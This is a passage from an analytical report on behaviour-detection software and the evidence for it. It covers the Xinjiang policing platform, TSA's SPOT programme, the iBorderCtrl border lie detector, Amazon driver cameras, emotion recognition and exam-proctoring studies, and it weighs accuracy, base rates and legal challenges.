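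OHCHR's account of the platform is not fully independent, because it cites Human Rights Watch's analysis of the app along with leaked documents. But its interviews are separate evidence that people lost their liberty for the kinds of conduct the app listed. In its formal reply, quoted by WorldECR (2022), a trade publication on export controls, China said the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies".

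The government's best argument is that there have been no attacks since 2016. But in those years the authorities also detained large numbers of people, set up thousands of police posts and confiscated passports, so it is impossible to credit the software in particular. Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim, because the government tightly controls information about violence in the region.

### When the alert is correct

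The platform's rules would have been a poor way to find terrorists, even by the government's own figures. The white paper reports 12,995 arrests of terrorists from 2014 to early 2019, about one for every 2,000 residents. Suppose a rule such as "unusual electricity use" flagged 1% of the population, or 260,000 people. Even if it flagged all of those terrorists, 95% of the people flagged would be innocent. Because Chinese law defines terrorism very broadly, the share planning violence would be even smaller than the remaining 5%.

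The platform was set to report calls from abroad, and Ms. T had received four. The alert was correct, so the familiar problem of low precision does not explain what happened to her. A more accurate system would only have found more people like her, whereas a better detector at Kenwood High School would have recognised Taki Allen's crisp packet and raised no alert.

Human Rights Watch doubts that finding violent extremists was a central aim. If the aim was to identify people whose loyalty the authorities doubted, a foreign phone call or a donation to a mosque may have been what the designers wanted to detect. One man on the Aksu List was sent to a camp because officials could not "eliminate" their suspicion of him, and an error rate cannot measure the harm of such a rule.

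Police everywhere follow up weak clues, most of which lead nowhere, and a question about an electricity bill need not do much harm. In Xinjiang, though, the answer could lead to indefinite detention with no way to appeal. Changing the definition of suspicion, or the consequences of a flag, would have done more for the people affected than improving the software. The EU has taken the first approach by banning certain predictions of crime based on profiling.

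### What is known about 2025 and 2026

The app dates from November 2017 and the Aksu List from late 2018, so neither shows how the platform works today. Nobody appears to have published an equally detailed examination since. Even if all the training centres have closed, the police may still be using the platform. OHCHR noted in 2022 that the laws behind the system were still in force and that more people seemed to be going to prison instead of to the centres.

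It is also unclear how much Chinese police elsewhere use software to predict who will commit a crime. In November 2025 Chongqing adopted a public-safety regulation, the Chongqing Municipal People's Congress' *重庆市平安建设条例* (2025). It has chapters on "closed-loop control" and "digital empowerment", and its general aims include preventing crime and defusing social risks. These provisions would fit predictive policing, but they do not show that the city's police score individuals.

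Evidence that police used emotion recognition is weaker still. The Xinjiang app used facial recognition to check that a face matched an identity photograph, and none of its known functions involved reading emotions. The reasons on the Aksu List include "unstable thoughts", but that was presumably an official's opinion rather than a measurement.

### The 2025 camera regulations

China's main new rules on public cameras took effect on 1 April 2025. Xinhua's *China tightens public security camera management for privacy protection* (2025), a report by the state news agency, presents them as a way to protect privacy while maintaining public safety. The text of the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) contains some real protections:

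- Nobody may install cameras in places such as hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets and changing rooms.
- Operators must put up clear signs and register their systems with the police.
- Operators must log who views footage and why.
- They must keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete it once it has served its purpose, unless another law says otherwise.

These rules would help someone filmed in a changing room, but they hardly limit what the police infer from footage. They define a camera system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores images, and no article deals with analysing behaviour. They mention faces only in a rule about protecting people's details when footage becomes public. French law, by contrast, restricts the software used for the Olympics to a list of predefined events.

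Article 20 comes closest to limiting the police. It allows state bodies to consult footage only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require. In principle, this could rule out searching everyone's movements for odd patterns. But the regulations leave enforcement against the police to the police themselves or other government departments, and do not require a court's permission for a search. Members of the public may report abuses, but they would first have to learn that software had flagged them.

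The regulations also cover only video. Even read strictly, they would not apply to the phone, electricity and petrol records on which the Xinjiang platform relied, including the records of Ms. T's four calls.

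## Borders: detecting deception in travellers

From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) posted officers at airports to pick out dangerous passengers by their behaviour. In 2016 the EU began funding researchers to build software that would question travellers and score their faces for signs of lying. A border officer or kiosk can observe a traveller's face, voice and posture for only a few minutes, whereas Xinjiang's platform drew on years of records about each person. Nobody has shown that either the American officers or the European software could reliably find travellers who meant harm.

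### Watching the airport queue

TSA called its programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. By 2012 it employed about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The officers used a scoring system much like the one in an automated alert. They worked in pairs and had less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger in the queue. Their training covered 94 signs of stress, fear and deception, and they gave points for the signs they saw. A passenger who reached a set total had a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, during which the officers looked for more signs. This took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if the passenger then reached a higher total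 or if they found something like a forged passport.

The scores were inconsistent because they depended on officers' judgement. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret certain signs differently. The rate at which officers referred passengers for a search ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor. TSA suggested that this could be because airports have different kinds of passengers, but it had no comparable data to support this.

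### How well people detect lies

GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies over 60 years. On average, people judging from behaviour could tell lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. One of the meta-analyses also found that people expect liars to move their hands and feet more. In experiments liars moved them less, so officers who treated fidgeting as a sign of lying may have been mistaken.

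A student telling a small lie in a laboratory is very different from a terrorist carrying a bomb, so TSA could fairly argue that the laboratory evidence is less relevant to its work. It would still need separate evidence that officers can recognise a terrorist.

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, tried to supply some in 2011. Its study compared passengers whom officers had picked using SPOT with others picked at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. These are impressive ratios, but GAO found several reasons not to trust them:

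- The officers who searched the passengers knew how each one had been selected, so they may have searched the random group less carefully.
- Passengers picked by SPOT already had enough points for a search, so they needed fewer extra points to reach the police, and only the police could arrest them.
- Some officers chose "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind, and some airports left out certain types of passenger.

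Many of the arrests in the SPOT group were for outstanding warrants, drunkenness or disorderly conduct. Finding drunk passengers is useful, but officers can do it without a theory of deception.

A small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country suggests that selecting passengers by appearance could also produce such results. In an initial comparison, passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to face further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who looked similar. They concluded that the original result was due more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

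At the 49 American airports that GAO analysed, officers made about 61,000 referrals in two years. They sent about 8,700 of those passengers to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of everyone referred. Arrests are a poor measure of success for a programme meant to stop terrorists, but TSA had no better one. It rarely learned what other agencies found out about the few cases it passed to them for possible links to terrorism.

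GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until TSA had valid evidence. The department refused, arguing that GAO had used different statistical methods and reached misleading conclusions. GAO replied that it had repeated the department's analysis using the same methods before extending it.

TSA then cut its list to 36 signs, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and cited 178 sources for them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that 137 of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, leaving 28 of the 36 signs without any. At that point the programme still had about 2,400 officers and cost $186 million, according to BuzzFeed.

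TSA ended its stand-alone behaviour detection programme in early fiscal year 2018 and made the programme's officers ordinary screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) notes that screeners trained in behaviour detection still used it, mostly to support teams with sniffer dogs. TSA banned racial profiling, but none of its seven checklists for supervising behaviour detection included checking for signs of profiling.

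### How iBorderCtrl scored an answer

GAO's 2013 review was slightly more positive about computers. People get tired and miss very brief movements, and some researchers thought software could combine many faint signs that no officer would notice. The EU's iBorderCtrl project tried to do this. It was due to run for three years from September 2016 with €4.5 million in EU funding, according to *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, a briefing by Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament who sued for the project's documents.

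O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe the part of the system that was meant to detect lies. Travellers would register before their journey and answer questions from an on-screen border guard while a camera filmed their faces. The software would then process each answer in several steps:

1. Neural networks find the head and eyes in each frame of the video.
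2. Other networks record details such as whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed.
3. The software summarises how these details change during each second of video, using 38 measurements of the face, eyes and head.
4. A final network gives each second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).
5. The software averages the scores for every second in which it could see the face and both eyes.

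If d₁ to dₙ are the scores for the n usable seconds, the score for the answer is:

D = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n

The software labels the answer truthful if D is −0.05 or lower and deceptive if it is +0.05 or higher. It gives no verdict for values in between.

The software learns combinations of movements from examples of people lying and telling the truth, whereas TSA's officers use a list of suspicious signs. It therefore doesn't depend on a psychologist being right that a sign such as fidgeting indicates deception. But nobody can tell a traveller what they did to seem dishonest, which makes the score very hard to challenge.

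In the planned version, the on-screen guard would also change its manner according to the traveller's score. If it became colder towards travellers whose scores suggested deception, an early mistake could make an honest person nervous and so affect their later scores.

### The suitcase experiment

O'Shea and colleagues tested the software on 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered as themselves. The other 17 received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. A member of the research team then put a perfume box in each of their suitcases. The box held a forbidden item, such as soap powder representing drugs, some seeds, or a test tube representing a biological weapon. All 32 volunteers answered 13 questions, including "What is in your case?" The on-screen guard was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a hidden person chose when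 to play each question.

The software was about 97% accurate when its training data included other moments from the same person's interview. It was much less accurate with new people. In nine runs, the researchers trained it on 30 volunteers and tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one lying. Average accuracy was 75.6% for the truthful volunteers and 73.7% for the liars. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a border system, which would almost always be used on people who were not in its training data.

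These figures are probably still too high. The researchers set the thresholds by hand using data from the same experiment, which tends to inflate the results. Some volunteers scored exactly 50%, which is impossible with 13 answers, so the figures also seem to exclude answers on which the software gave no verdict.

The software's accuracy varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. It got every verdict right for five of the nine liars but only 10% of them right for another. It was right on most answers in 13 of the 18 tests. With so few tests, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 90%.

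Sorting the published results by sex reveals another problem:

| Volunteers tested | Number of tests | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lying women | 5 | 87% |
| Lying men | 4 | 57% |
| Truthful men | 8 | 80% |
| Truthful women | 1 | 38% |

One would expect this pattern if the software tended to judge women deceptive whether or not they were lying. Seven of the ten women in the experiment were liars, compared with ten of the 22 men, so a model could have learned to use sex as a clue. The evidence is weak, especially because only one test involved a truthful woman. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance in sex and ethnicity might have affected the results, and say that a larger dataset would help.

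### Why mock lies are weak evidence

The volunteers had permission to lie and little to lose if the software caught them. A drug smuggler faces prison, which might make the signs of lying stronger, but may also have rehearsed the story for weeks. An honest traveller may be exhausted, afraid of officials or struggling with a foreign language. The experiment reproduced none of these conditions, so the software could be more or less accurate at a real border.

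The liars had also just learned a new name and life story, so the software may have detected the effort of remembering them rather than the lying. A smuggler travelling under their own name would need to make that effort only when asked about their suitcase. Giving the truthful volunteers unfamiliar facts to remember as well would have helped to show whether the software was detecting lies or the effort of remembering.

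In a field test, the difficulty is that nobody knows which travellers are lying. Officers could search everyone the software flags and a random sample of those it clears, without being told who was flagged. This would avoid the main flaw in the American study. But if only one traveller in 1,000 is carrying something illegal, the sample would have to be very large to include even a handful of such people.

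The project planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, starting in the laboratory, according to SecurityBrief UK's *EU to roll out digital lie detectors at border security checkpoints* (2018). In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered honestly, but the system judged four of her 16 answers false. One person's result proves little, but it is consistent with an error rate of about one in four.

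### One liar in a thousand

Suppose 100,000 travellers take the interview and 100 of them lie. Suppose also that the software correctly classifies 76% of liars and 76% of truthful travellers, which is slightly better than in the experiment.

| Travellers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 liars | 76 | 24 |
| 99,900 truthful travellers | 23,976 | 75,924 |

The base-rate formula gives:

precision = 76 / (76 + 23,976) ≈ 0.3%

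The software would therefore flag more than 300 honest travellers for every liar. If each flag led to a 13-minute check, like TSA's, the checks would take about 5,200 hours and catch at most 76 people. Even if the software were right about 95% of liars and 95% of honest travellers, less than 2% of the people it flagged would be lying.

The assumed rate of one liar in 1,000 may be too low, since travellers probably tell many small lies about money, relationships or why they are visiting. A higher rate would raise precision, but many of the extra correct alerts would not help border security, because they would catch people hiding things like an affair.

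The developers respond that the lie detector would never decide anything alone. According to Intelligent Automation Network's *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?*, the system produces a risk score and border guards make the final decision. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* describes the lie detector as one part of a larger system that also included biometric identity checks, document checks and risk assessment.

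This reply is reasonable up to a point, because even a weak clue can help when combined with other evidence. If a strange document had already raised the chance that a traveller was lying to 10%, a flag from the software would raise it to about 26%, and a "truthful" verdict would lower it to about 3%. These figures are right only if the 76% accuracy holds at a real border and the software's mistakes are unrelated to those of the other checks.

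For most travellers, though, the flag would be the only reason to look at them more closely. A guard could then check their passport and luggage, but could not usefully check the software's assessment of their face, since people are barely better than chance at spotting lies. If a guard made the final decision, fewer people would be wrongly turned away, but travellers might still face thousands of needless delays and searches.

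### The AVATAR kiosk

Researchers at the University of Arizona had already developed a similar machine called AVATAR, a kiosk with an on-screen interviewer that has used eye tracking to look for deception. In 2012 its developers tested an early version with border guards from several EU countries. They also field-tested AVATAR at the southern US border with people applying for a trusted-traveller scheme, which offers faster crossings to travellers who pass background checks. Little is publicly known about the results. The applicants were convenient for testing whether people could use the kiosk, but probably included too few liars to measure how well it detected them.

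AVATAR and iBorderCtrl both automate the interview but use different signals. O'Shea and colleagues say that interviewing systems like the Arizona team's tend to rely on the voice or the skin's electrical activity, and treat arousal as a sign of deception. Sensors can measure arousal fairly directly, but a traveller may be agitated because they are late for a flight or have had trouble with border guards before. iBorderCtrl doesn't rely on arousal alone, though its model is based on the assumption that stress and mental effort will affect how liars move.

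### Breyer's lawsuit

In November 2018 Breyer asked the European Commission for iBorderCtrl's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency that managed the grant released some of the material but withheld most of it, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. Breyer sued in March 2019. The courts decided what the public was entitled to read, and did not rule on whether the lie detector worked or was lawful.

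Breyer won in part. *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the EU General Court's judgment of 15 December, held that the agency had wrongly failed to answer his request for documents about the project's approval. The agency also had to release all of one document about the ethics adviser and at least parts of several others, including the reports on ethics, law and the risks of profiling. It could keep the technical progress reports secret.

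Breyer had also argued that the public interest should override commercial secrecy altogether. The General Court agreed that people have an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and whether public money should pay for it. But since iBorderCtrl was only a research project, the court thought the debate could rely on the results the researchers had to publish.

He appealed on this point and lost on 7 September 2023. DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Court of Justice nevertheless found two errors in the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had treated the right of governments and EU institutions to see the results as a safeguard for the public, although that access is confidential. It had also relied on the researchers' duty to respect fundamental rights, even though that duty does not prove that they complied. Neither error changed the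 outcome, because the General Court had given other sufficient reasons.

In *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer says the released documents prove that everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. This is his interpretation, and he was campaigning against the technology. Research projects also commonly examine legal obstacles to products that do not yet exist. In *EU*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes the stronger criticism that transparency matters most at the start of a publicly funded project, not after the research is over.

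The General Court's position has some merit for the technical evidence. O'Shea and colleagues' paper had been public since 2018, and it contains enough detail for outsiders to find serious weaknesses in the experiment. But a paper on accuracy cannot replace an ethical assessment, and the public could not read even part of the project's ethical assessment until after its planned end date.

### Borders in 2025 and 2026

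It is unclear whether any border authority was scoring travellers for deception in 2025 or 2026. Members of the iBorderCtrl team continued the research for a time after the project, publishing a further paper on automated lie detection, Khan, Crockett and colleagues' *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* (2021). AlgorithmWatch lists four related EU border projects, FLEXI-cross, FOLDOUT, TRESSPASS and SMILE, but these may not have tried to detect lies.

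O'Shea and colleagues had expected their software to complement the EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025. That system records the faces, fingerprints and border crossings of travellers from outside the EU, but does not assess whether they are telling the truth. It can show that someone has overstayed, which a guard can check against dates. Authorities would still have a legal route to adding a lie detector, because the EU's AI Act generally classifies such tools as high-risk instead of banning them at borders.

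In the United States, trained TSA screeners were still using behaviour detection in 2019, after the agency had ended its separate programme for it. It is unclear how many still use it and which signs they look for.

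## Workers and exam candidates: inferring emotion, inattention and cheating

Employers and universities can watch people for hours at a time, and few of those people can refuse. A shopper who dislikes the cameras can go to another shop, but a driver who covers the camera may lose the job, and a student who turns off the webcam may fail the exam. Employers mostly use behaviour detection to look for distraction, tiredness and idleness, and sometimes to infer emotions, while exam software looks for signs of cheating. The software usually detects simple things, such as a turned head or an idle keyboard, and people disagree about how much these reveal of a person's attention, feelings or honesty.

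### Cameras on delivery drivers

A driver-facing camera tracks the eyelids, gaze and head. One common measure of drowsiness is the share of time, over about a minute, that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. To detect distraction, the software may time how long the driver looks away from the road, or recognise an object such as a phone. These signals relate directly to the danger, because a driver whose eyes are shut cannot see the road.

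Since July 2026, all new cars, vans, lorries and buses in the EU have had to warn their drivers about both drowsiness and distraction. The EU's rules forbid sharing the data from these warning systems with third parties. An employer's camera can use the same signals, but it may report them to people who decide the driver's pay.

The best-known example is Amazon, which began putting Netradyne cameras in its American delivery vans in 2021. Drivers had to sign a consent form or lose their work. Carscoops, a motoring site, describes a four-lens camera that records and analyses the driver's face and body for the whole shift. It checks seat belt and radio use, following distance and behaviour at traffic signals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*. When the software detects an "event", it uploads the footage for Amazon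 and the contractor that employs the driver.

These events affect a weekly safety score, which helps determine drivers' bonuses and prizes. Contractors also get certain bonuses, towards costs such as repairs, only if their drivers' combined scores reach the top grade, "fantastic", according to Business Insider. The technology site Motherboard, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, quoted a contractor in Washington who complained that Amazon was really using the cameras "not to pay delivery companies".

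In Fortune's *Amazon delivery driver breaks down AI surveillance in vans* (2023), a driver named Girts says she has to pull over to sip her coffee because drinking at the wheel counts as distraction, as does touching the central console to connect her phone. She also mentions a colleague who received a violation for using a phone when he had scratched his beard. Drivers told Motherboard that the cameras had penalised them for looking in a side mirror or being cut off by another car.

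These complaints need different remedies. A better detector would not classify beard-scratching as a phone call, but it would still flag Girts's coffee, because Amazon has chosen to treat drinking as distraction even though it is legal. Penalising a glance at the mirror is worse, because it discourages something careful drivers do.

The contractor disputed the alert about the beard. A commentary in the AI Incident Database says that contractors can contest an event but rarely do, because there are hundreds a week and Amazon almost never reverses one. A low reversal rate could mean that the alerts are accurate or that the appeals process is poor, and Amazon has not published the figures needed to tell. UPS drivers have more protection, because their union contract bars the company from disciplining them based solely on data, according to Input's *Amazon plans to spy on its drivers using AI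 equipped cameras*.

Amazon defends the cameras on safety grounds, and said in 2021 that accidents had fallen by 48% during a pilot covering more than two million miles. The pilot ran from April to October 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic almost everywhere, so the cameras may not have caused the drop. Amazon does not appear to have published a comparison with similar vans without cameras.

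Jennifer Bell and colleagues at the US government's workplace-safety institute made such a comparison in a trial published in 2017. They put monitoring devices in 315 vehicles at two companies. Warning lights in the cab did not significantly reduce risky driving compared with a control group. When supervisors also went through the video with drivers and coached them, the odds of risky driving fell to about half those in the control group. The researchers measured risky driving, not crashes, and the devices were simpler than Amazon's, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from coaching. The Washington contractor said he had received no training on how to use the cameras, so his drivers may have been monitored without getting much of that benefit.

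### Minutes without a keystroke

Software that monitors office workers often measures their activity at the computer. On 19 December 2024, CNIL fined a French property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). The company's software recorded a period of "inactivity" whenever someone working from home did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time of 3 to 15 minutes. It also took regular screenshots, as the GDPR Enforcement Tracker notes. In the office, two cameras continuously recorded video and sound, including in a staff break area.

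Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports in *Employee monitoring at work* that the company used the software to track working time and judge productivity, and could deduct pay for unexplained inactivity. Even if the software counted keystrokes perfectly, it could miss work such as phoning a client or reading a contract, and it could treat an employee who nudged the mouse every two minutes as active when they were doing nothing.

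HR Policy Global's *GDPR* reports that the company said in its defence that it had used the measures for only 11 weeks and had told employees about them orally. Arthur Cox gives a longer period for the software, from September 2021 to October 2022. CNIL cited GDPR articles on excessive data collection, lack of a legal basis, failure to inform staff properly, poor security and the lack of an impact assessment. The decision still allows employers to record working hours, which they can do without taking screenshots.

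### Emotion in a voice

Call centres can use software to analyse every conversation instead of having a supervisor listen to a few. The software measures speech features such as pace, pitch, loudness and pauses, and may also transcribe the words. Cogito, an American company, sold a version that prompted agents during calls. It showed a speedometer if they were talking too fast, a coffee cup if they sounded tired and a heart if the software classified the call as needing more empathy.

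The speedometer is easy to check, because anyone can count words per minute. Empathy is harder to check. An agent may sound flat because of a cold, an accent or a day of identical calls, and a caller may still find that agent helpful.

In 2022 the Hungarian data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints over software that analysed recorded calls for customers' emotions and ranked dissatisfied customers for staff to call back. This is one of the milder uses of emotion recognition; a call-centre agent whose recordings suggest a bad attitude could face more serious consequences. The EU now bans most emotion inference at work and in education.

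### Expression, feeling and conduct

A claim that software can "recognise anger" may refer to any of three tasks: judging whether a face looks angry to other people, inferring whether the person is actually angry, or predicting what the person will do next, such as shout at a customer. Success at one task is little guide to success at the others, because an actor can look angry without being angry, and most angry employees never hit anyone.

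Much of the scientific dispute is about inferring feelings from facial expressions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The review drew on more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. It examined how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, which is similar to recall, and how specific that face is to the emotion. If people often make the face for other reasons, a system that infers the emotion from it would produce false positives.

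Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to infer a feeling from a face. Expressions varied between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. A scowl often conveyed something other than an emotion, such as concentration.

In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* puts the figure at about 35% for people in urban cultures. The higher figure includes partial scowls, which may explain the difference. By either figure, a detector that looked only for scowls would miss most anger.

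The base rate makes matters worse. Suppose an employee is angry for 5% of the working day and scowls for a quarter of that time. Suppose the same employee also scowls for 5% of the rest of the day, while squinting at a spreadsheet, for example. Then:

precision = (0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

About four in five scowls would be unrelated to anger, even if the software recognised every scowl correctly. The 5% figures are invented, but making a sensible decision about an employee would require some idea of the real figures.

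Some emotion researchers think this criticism applies mainly to an outdated theory. In a 2019 reply, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that expressions carry a great deal of meaning even though they do not match six emotions one to one. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), which Cowen led, provides some evidence for this. It analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they saw, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished their emotional experiences.

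That is good evidence that faces contain information about feelings, which Barrett and colleagues do not deny. But a real pattern across 45,000 videos can still be a poor guide to what one employee feels at a given moment. Cowen founded Hume AI, which sells emotion-analysis software. His commercial interest is a reason to want others to repeat the findings, though it does not refute them.

Professional actors also vary in the facial expressions they use to show the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

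### Newer evidence on faces and voices

People often disagree about how to label a facial expression. For *Chehre* (2026), a collection of videos of facial expressions, 1,242 participants at a North American university chose the label that best described each one. Their agreement was 0.305 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most were women of about 20, so a more varied group might have agreed even less. A developer who trains a model on the most popular label hides this disagreement, and the model's output may look much more certain than the participants were.

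Inferring emotion loses more information. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) compared software's labels with what people using a conversational program said they felt. The software's facial analysis was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. When users reported paying attention, it labelled 62.5% of the cases as disgust. The test was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but mistaking attention for disgust matters in offices and exams, where many people look seriously at a screen.

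Some feelings are easier to detect than others. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, a Korean study from June 2026, found that automated scores for positive expressions rose strongly with the joy people reported while watching videos. It found no significant relationship between reported sadness and negative expressions, perhaps because people watching alone barely moved their faces. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 review, describes the link between feelings and facial expressions as better than chance but weak and variable. It argues for more research on spontaneous expressions, since posed ones can make the link look stronger.

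The closest recent evidence on call-centre software comes from *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026). The researchers trained models on podcast speech that listeners had rated for activation (how calm or excited a speaker sounds) and valence (how negative or positive a speaker sounds). They then tested the models on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. Their measure equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

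When rating activation, or how excited a speaker is, an audio model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings of the monologues but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. The listeners' activation ratings did not agree with the speakers' either, so a supervisor listening to a call may be just as wrong about how excited someone feels, although the supervisor can ask them. The models did somewhat better on valence, or how positive or negative the emotion is, where the best scored 0.34 against the speakers' ratings.

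Scores for valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the speakers were talking about something that mattered to them personally, and fell almost to zero when the subject mattered little to them. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model to judge importance, so the division is approximate. If the pattern holds in call centres, the software would work best on a customer whose insurance claim has just failed, and worst on an agent reading out the terms of a contract. That would make the case for scoring agents weaker than the case for finding unhappy customers.

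People also control their faces for social reasons. *From seeing to showing*, a September 2026 review of brain research, notes that expressions sometimes contradict what people feel. Waiters, nurses and call-centre agents control the emotions they show as part of their work. Software that rewards a smile or a warm tone may measure a skill that the job requires. An employer could defend it on those terms without claiming to know what the employee feels.

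There is even less evidence that apparent emotion predicts conduct. TSA never showed that signs of fear and stress could identify dangerous passengers. An employer who wanted to predict resignations or violence from faces would need to follow the flagged employees and a comparable group for months. A study showing that viewers agreed about who looked angry would not be enough.

### What exam software flags

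Remote proctoring software spread quickly during the pandemic, when students had to take exams at home. It records them through a webcam and microphone, often restricts what they can do on the computer, and marks moments for a teacher to review.

Proctorio, one of the main products, gives each exam session a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 60 or more counts as high. The level combines measures such as head and eye movement, noise, copying and pasting, leaving the room and a second face in the picture. The teacher chooses how much weight each receives. Proctorio also flags abnormalities, meaning behaviour that differs from the rest of the group. Respondus Monitor, a rival, gives a low, medium or high "priority" for review. Its flags include a missing face, a different person in the frame and an interrupted internet connection.

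Little of what the software flags is cheating in itself. A student who looks away from the screen may be reading notes, working out a sum on paper or just thinking. The software is therefore closest to video anomaly detection, with classmates' behaviour as the norm. It has the same weakness as the TSA's list of signs, because honest but nervous people may produce many of the signals.

### Six students told to cheat

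Researchers testing proctoring software rarely know who actually cheated. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands that solved this problem by assigning roles to 30 paid computer-science students. Six had to cheat by any method they liked, five had to act nervously without cheating, and the other 19 took the test normally.

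| | Students | Flagged as suspicious by Proctorio | Suspected by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaters | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest students, including the nervous ones | 24 | 0 | 1 |

Several cheaters ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, so they could use the real computer to search the web or message friends. Others got answers over a voice call, and one used paper notes and a phone. The software flagged the unusual screen size that virtual machines produced, but it also flagged many honest students for the same reason.

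No session reached the default threshold for high suspicion. The highest level was 51, and honest students had the two highest levels. One cheater ranked third, so a university that always reviewed the top fifth of sessions would at least have looked at that recording. Bergmans and colleagues also used their knowledge of who had cheated to try to design settings that would expose each cheater, but no settings worked for three of the six.

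The human reviewers could not see the students' hands or laps on the webcams, and scans of the room were often blurred. They found watching whole recordings so boring that they skipped to the moments the software had marked, and they only spot-checked sessions with low suspicion levels. They were therefore likely to miss any cheating that the software missed.

Six cheaters are too few to establish that the software's recall is zero. If it caught 30% of such students, it would still miss all six about one time in eight. These cheaters were also unusually skilled, could compare methods and had been asked to concentrate on technical ones. But an earlier informal trial had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect ordinary cheat sheets, and security researchers who examined four exam products used by American law schools found the protections in all of them easy to bypass. The fact that the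 software flagged no honest students should be treated with the same caution, since this would also be true of a system that never flagged anyone.

Proctorio responded by citing three other studies with larger and more varied samples, according to Motherboard. None was a controlled experiment, so they could not measure how many cheaters the software missed.

Most students in the Twente experiment nevertheless believed that proctoring would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo. Research they review gives this belief some support. In one study of two online courses, average scores fell by 10% to 20% after the university introduced Respondus Monitor, which suggests that students had been cheating before, though anxiety could also lower scores. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 students who took exams through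 Proctorio and found that students feared being wrongly flagged.

Any deterrent effect may also fade as students learn how little the software detects. Cheating has also become easier since 2020, when it often required a friend on a call, because a chatbot on a phone below the webcam can now answer most undergraduate exam questions in seconds. Bergmans and colleagues suggest having a person watch a small group live, without recording, which would probably deter casual cheating about as well as the software but would not stop technical methods either.

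### Flags and skin tone

The Twente experiment was too small to compare groups of students. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) compared Respondus Monitor's output across groups, using the records of 357 students who had used the software at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The records came from one exam in each of four large science courses, and the researchers classified skin tone from photographs.

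| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

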